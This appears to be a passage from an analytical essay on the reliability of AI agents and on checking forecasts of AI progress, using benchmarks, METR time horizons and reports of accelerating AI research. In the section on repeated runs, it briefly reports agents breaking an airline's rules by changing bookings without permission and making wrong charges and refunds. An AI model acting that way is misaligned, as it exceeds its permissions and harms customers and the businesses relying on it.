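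An agent that completes a certain refund correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting it right for all of eight customers who ask for it. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent would have to reduce its error rate from 10% to 1.3%.

Pass@k looks similar but is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the same refund, pass@8 is above 99.99%. Pass@k is useful when a reliable check can pick out the good attempt, as a test suite sometimes can. For a refund agent, pass^k is much more relevant because the first attempt reaches the customer.

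Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. The table gives four possible agents, each attempting ten tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five tasks always succeed, five never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B: five always succeed, five succeed 60% of the time | 80% | 51% | almost 100% |
| C: every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 17% | almost 100% |
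| D: eight always succeed, two never do | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Suppose a shop replaces the model behind agent A, and the result is agent B. The average score rises by 30 points, but the share of tasks the agent can complete eight times in a row barely changes. If the new model produces agent D instead, both measures rise by 30 points. The two upgrades look the same on a benchmark that reports only the average.

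The difference also affects how well restricting the agent's scope works. With agent D, the shop can give staff the two tasks the agent can't do and let it handle the other eight unsupervised. With agent C, no choice of tasks raises the success rate above 80%, so the shop has to either check every refund or use a more accurate model. GPT-4o falls between these extremes, with a 61% average and a pass^8 of about 25% on the retail tasks.

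### Two years of models on repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks was GAIA, which tests general assistants on 165 tasks involving web browsing and files. The other was 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline half of τ-bench. The researchers left out the rest because earlier work had found errors in them.

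They set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny differences in how busy servers do arithmetic. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data, then asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks make it easier for agents to behave consistently, which would support restricting an agent's scope. They also note that the two tests differ in difficulty and in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

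Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is 1 for a task that the agent always completes or always fails, 0 for one that it completes half the time, and 0.64 for one that it completes 90% of the time. Consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can find several ways to approach the same task.

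This measure can make a useful improvement look like a setback. Agent A in the table scores 1 and agent B scores 0.52, although B does everything A can and also completes five more tasks 60% of the time. A model that is starting to succeed at hard tasks will be inconsistent on them at first. Agents may therefore have become more useful despite the flat trend, but the trend does suggest that higher averages have come partly from tasks an employer can't yet rely on agents to complete.

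Other results don't depend on that definition. The agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The newest models were only modestly better at handling rewording. A shop that standardises its own prompts still can't control how customers phrase their requests.

Agents also became better at estimating how often they are right. Recent models, especially Claude, were well calibrated, meaning they succeeded on roughly 80% of the tasks where they reported 80% confidence. But an employer can't tell from calibration alone which results to check. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the employer find the 10% it got wrong.

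An agent can pass doubtful cases to staff if its confidence scores are good at separating its successes from its failures, and then nobody has to write a rule for sorting cases in advance. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability, called discrimination, as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has not improved noticeably and has become worse in some of the most recent models. A better model that also had good discrimination would make it easier to restrict the agent's scope, as well as reducing mistakes.

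The newest models were also much less likely to break the airline's rules, for example by changing a booking without permission. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Each test used only one scaffold, and the study ends with models from mid-2026, so a better scaffold or a later model could improve on these results.

### What carries over

One reason for optimism is that models seem to improve on messy work too. Kinniment and colleagues found gains on hard-to-score tasks in METR's November update, and the ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved. The code that maintainers reviewed became better as well as more likely to pass its tests. None of these improvements would have happened if models were only learning to satisfy automatic graders.

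Automatic scoring can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI found that problems drawn from open-source projects don't always make clean tests, because people wrote the bug reports and code while working together, often over long discussions. A project's tests may reject a working solution because it differs from the one the developers chose. The errors in the τ-bench airline tasks had a similar effect, since the models' accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks.

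In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers' agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often, while people still set priorities and judged the results. But in November, it reported that its models did worse on work assigned by employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which were easier to do and to check.

Naam's ratios imply that, at 80% success, agents could handle tasks of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work and about nine minutes in Google's, while estimates based on benchmark scores for the same models exceed six hours. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clean tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them.

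Some of the difference may come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of assigned tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, that alone cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. An employer still has to deal with the impossible tasks, but supplying the missing files would help more than waiting for a better model.

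Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. That comparison may understate the models' progress, because the researchers gave their agents more complex work over the same year. If tasks of the same length became harder, the horizon could grow slowly even with rapid improvement in the agents.

Paid freelance work is a demanding test because the projects come from real clients and people judge the whole result. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, has 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's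 work. Manus, the best agent at release, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

That score predates all the 2026 models, so it is a baseline and only weak evidence of what agents can do now. Such scores can also stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, because one bad part can make a client reject the whole project. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client will accept it only if all ten are good. An agent that gets each part right 70% of the time, independently, completes about 3% of such projects. At 90% per part it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. An agent can therefore score low on whole projects while already doing most of the parts well, and a freelancer who checks and repairs each part could use it long before a client could hire it to work alone.

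## Short-range forecasts and the signs that would test them

Because success on whole projects can rise suddenly, this year's score is a poor guide to next year's. Forecasters instead extend a trend, predict scores from a model's general ability, or ask people who follow the field. Many of their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, and more of them underestimated new models than overestimated them.

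### Predicting a score from a release date

Apollo Research published the most explicit forecast, in February 2025. It worked in three steps:

1. It drew a straight line through the Elo ratings of leading models by release date. These ratings work like chess ratings and come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
2. It ran 17 models in the same simple scaffold, with a command line, Python and a file editor, and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a test score.
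3. It extended the line to January 2026 and used the curve to turn the expected rating into a score.

In symbols, with a, b, c and d fitted to the data:

Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × Elo + b)))

Release date is a proxy for larger training runs and better algorithms. Apollo tested six versions of the method on 38 older models, fitting each version to early releases and predicting later ones. Predicting Elo from the release date and then the score from Elo typically missed leading models' scores by about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when Apollo predicted the score directly from the date. Some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about the likely error after a year.

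Apollo forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified using only results from its simple scaffold. Its 87% forecast also used the best public results, many from scaffolds built for the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in Apollo's scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 74.4% in a plain scaffold, and the best result from any agent was 80.9%. Apollo's forecast was therefore 20 points too low for the plain agent and six points too high for the best one. On Apollo's curve, a plain agent would have reached 74.4% only around November 2026, so the models were most of a year ahead of the forecast, while the best agents were about three months behind it.

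Apollo underestimated the models and overestimated how much scaffolds would help. Its two forecasts were 33 points apart, slightly more than the gap between Sonnet's two scores, so it was in effect assuming that scaffolds would stay as valuable as they had been. The actual gap was 6.5 points. Apollo had warned that progress might be faster because its data came mostly from models made before reasoning training spread. Opus 4.5 had received that training, so it was not quite the plain agent Apollo had in mind.

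### What informed people expected

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's best scores on five tests. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 participants' forecasts. Most participants had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Test | Apollo, plain scaffold | Apollo, best scaffold | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
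|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey did well overall but did not clearly beat Apollo's curves. Apollo's forecasts for the best scaffold were slightly closer on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench, where Apollo had no results from highly tuned agents. Apollo had expected agents to match the experts around December 2026. Agents did so about a year earlier, but only on the five of the seven tasks that the winning model attempted.

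The survey asked about the best agent of any kind, so respondents did not have to separate models from scaffolds. Those who explained their high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified mostly cited better models. They argued that programming suits reasoning models and that developers train hard for this benchmark. They overshot by seven points, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the last problems would be. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved 87% of the problems, and a single agent would have needed to beat that to reach the median forecast.

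Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often ignored the existing trend. Many also thought developers would hesitate to publish high hacking scores, so part of the 20-point error came from predictions about disclosure rather than about agents' capabilities.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew nearly fivefold. This growth doesn't show which driver was responsible, because customers will pay more for a better model and also for a product that confines the same model to a job it does well.

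### A scenario that ran fast and a sceptic who went too far

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. The best SWE-bench Verified score was still below 85% at the end of the year, while the best OSWorld score had passed 65%.

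In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared all of the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with actual results. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted gains would take about a year and a half. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario relied almost entirely on better models, and its error for 2025 came from expecting them too soon.

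Ruthenis (2025) made the opposite forecast in *A Bear Case*, posted that March. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would turn LLMs into reliable tools for "some fixed environments/tasks", but that they would fail outside those settings. On this view, companies could make agents dependable only by narrowing their work, and better models would just add to the list of suitable jobs.

Part of this has held up. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents became more reliable at structured customer service but barely more reliable at open-ended assistance, and METR's staff still do not consider AI-designed evaluations useful. But the claim that models would fail outside familiar settings was too strong. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, using a scaffold that gave it no help with the games.

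Ruthenis also misjudged scaffolds. He wrote that increasingly contrived scaffolds had brought almost no improvement, and he took the need for them as evidence that the models had no general ability for scaffolds to bring out. A specialised scaffold later added 82 points to one model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Within weeks the next model scored higher with a general scaffold, so the need for a scaffold turned out to be a poor sign of what the next model could do.

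### Twenty-four hours, a hundred, or twenty-seven

Extending a trend is the simplest way to forecast, but the resulting forecasts can be hard to score. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Cotra chose 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

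Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, only half of what Cotra had forecast for December. Measured in doublings, though, this was more than half of the growth she had expected for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, posted on 5 March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Her forecast, like *AI 2027*, had relied on better models, but she thought she had expected too little of them.

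Kinniment and colleagues then reported a longest horizon of 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her March one. The tasks had changed since the February estimate of 12 hours, which would have grown to about 70 by November at the 3.6-month doubling time they found. Either the new tasks are harder for their length or the February estimate was too high, which is possible given its confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast of time horizons therefore needs to specify the set of tasks as well as the date.

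Cotra's March post also suggests how better models might make decomposition more useful. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a project of any size by assigning pieces to the others.

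Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into smaller tasks would fully work, because people on such projects benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even partly, the length of the undivided task will matter less as horizons grow, and forecasts based on horizons alone will be too cautious for large software projects.

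Benjamin Todd's scorecard of October 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on questions of many kinds) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The test's questions are fixed and software checks the answers, so he had mainly underestimated the models.

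Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) had attributed part of the acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth would therefore speed up even if neither company's did, which forecasters can miss if they extrapolate from the total alone.

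### The forecasts now standing

If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, a year after METR's November result. With the seven-month doubling time of METR's original study, it would reach about 90 hours.

The AI Futures Project uses such trends to forecast when AI will take over programming and then research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their forecasts in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both estimates were closer than the old one to METR's later figure of 3.6 months. Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers combined from late 2029 to mid-2028.

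By August, the group had become less willing to rely on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They extrapolate the amount of uplift above 1, so if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling raises uplift to 2 and the next raises it to 3.

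Their latest timelines are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, whose timeline was the group's shortest, had previously given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

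Other forecasters revised their predictions in the same direction that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these revisions, including one from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Nearly all of these forecasts depend on better models, and few concern whether a shop could leave its refunds to an agent.

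### The speed-up at Anthropic

The November revisions are mainly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

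METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

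The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

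Some of the speed-up could also come from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, and METR's comparison period includes slower months from March 2024 onward, before reasoning models appeared.

One reader of the report (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fitted a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, and this more cautious reading still includes a substantial acceleration.

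Outsiders can't check the estimate of AI's share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be working to double overall progress:

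1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Algorithmic progress would need to triple if it had supplied half of the old growth, or rise 2.5-fold if it had supplied two-thirds.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra takes algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
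3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at around ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement with the other estimate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because both numbers are rough and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

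Few forecasters had expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. If METR is right, even specialists underestimated how quickly better models would help produce the next ones.

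### Why an employer may see less of it

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while the in-house figures Naam collected come from much messier work. The tasks in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI's and Google's agents complete 80% of the time in the companies' own research. Naam also used general capability scores to extend the METR trend to 1 September and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure of about 12 minutes.

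The November results suggest that this last comparison exaggerates the gap. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and earlier models' 80% horizons were a tenth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. That would put the current 80% horizon at about three to seven hours, 13 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. Part of Naam's gap therefore comes from extending a trend too far, and the rest from the difference between test tasks and real work.

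Agents could speed up researchers roughly tenfold and be dependable for only about 12 minutes, even within a single laboratory, although the two figures come from different companies. A researcher who hands over many small, well-defined pieces of work and checks each result can save a lot of time with an agent that is often wrong. In that case, narrowing the tasks would be contributing to the speed-up in model development, and an employer that lacks either such experts or quick ways to check the results should expect a smaller gain.

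### Six signs to watch

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, describes a slow scenario and a fast one. In the slow scenario, models keep improving on tidy problems with clear answers, and companies get better at extracting such problems from their work and giving them to the models. In the fast one, training carries over to messy work, and people let agents pursue goals for hours on the open internet. The slow scenario roughly corresponds to progress that comes mostly from narrower tasks, and the fast one to progress that comes mostly from better models.

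The post proposes watching whether agents resist tricks and scams, whether people use them for progressively longer tasks, and whether use spreads beyond enthusiasts. It describes AI's contribution to AI research as probably the most important sign, but one that people outside the laboratories probably could not see. METR's assessment has made it partly visible at one company. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra also suggested testing how well training on games and simulated environments carries over to tasks such as booking flights.

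These signs are broad, and several have no agreed measure. The table lists six signs that researchers or companies can measure more directly. For each, it gives the result to expect by the end of 2027 if narrower tasks are responsible for most of the progress, and the result to expect if better models are.

| Sign | Latest value | If better models dominate | If narrower tasks dominate | How it could mislead |
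|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | About 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Both horizons grow up to tenfold and the ratio changes little | METR's horizons grow slowly, while the ratio shrinks on the tasks companies assign | Success on very long tasks can lower the fitted 80% horizon |
| κ | 0.6 to 0.9 for most recent models, early 2026 | Little change, while λ keeps falling | Little change on METR's tasks, but closer to 1 on the tasks companies keep | A mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers it |
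| Gap between plain and task-specific scaffolds | 6.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025; about 70 for small models on ARC-AGI-3, late 2026 | Closes within months on any fixed test | Stays wide even for the newest models | Shrinks automatically as scores approach 100%, and reopens with each new test |
| Consistency over repeated runs | Low in all 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, up to mid-2026 | Agents complete more of a fixed list of tasks every time | Consistency rises only because companies drop the unreliable tasks | An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent |
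| Unsupervised run length | Longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns peaked above 45 minutes, January 2026 | The longest runs grow to several hours | Runs stay short while the number of agents grows | A faster model finishes the same work sooner |
| Range of tasks per deployment | Half of projects served limited uses or one department and 23% a whole company, Dynatrace's 2026 survey | Existing agents take on new kinds of work with little new engineering | Companies build more agents, each with a few tasks | One chat window can hide a dozen narrow agents |

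The horizon ratio is an uncertain guide to how dependable an agent is relative to its ability. It was 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was only 1 hour 10 minutes. METR (2026) warned in a January note that, because both horizons come from the same curve, the 80% horizon can fall when a model starts to succeed on a few very long tasks, even if it does no worse on short ones.

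*How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so one or two more successes would lengthen the horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers also train on heavily. A longer horizon could therefore reflect training on a narrow range of work, even if the test and scaffold stayed the same.

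κ is the least useful sign for telling the drivers apart, because both predict that it will barely move on METR's tasks. A hazard rate that fell within individual runs would be more informative, since it would suggest that new models had become better at recovering from mistakes late in a task.

Run length is easier to collect but needs adjusting for speed. If the longest tasks people hand over come to require ten times as much human working time, while the model becomes twice as fast, the longest runs grow only fivefold, from 45 minutes to just under four hours. Users can also lengthen runs by changing their settings. It would be more useful to compare the length of only those runs that users accept without corrections.

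The range of tasks an agent can handle gives the clearest contrast, because better models should widen it, while restricting scope keeps it narrow by design. But a company can also widen the range by connecting the agent to more tools, so it is more useful to measure how much engineering each new kind of task requires. If a refund agent needed three months of engineering before it could handle exchanges in 2026, and its successor needs a day to take on warranty claims in 2027, the improvement is probably due mostly to a better model. If every new task still takes three months, each addition is another narrow agent, even if customers see a single product.

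A company can run a small version of the consistency test by saving 50 of its real tasks now, including some its agent fails, and running each one eight times whenever a new model appears, always in the same scaffold. If the agent completes 20 of the tasks in all eight runs today and 35 a year from now, the new models have added 15 dependable tasks. If the number stays at 20 but customers see fewer mistakes, the company has improved its choice of tasks or its checks. The company also needs a trustworthy way to score the 400 runs, which 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not have.
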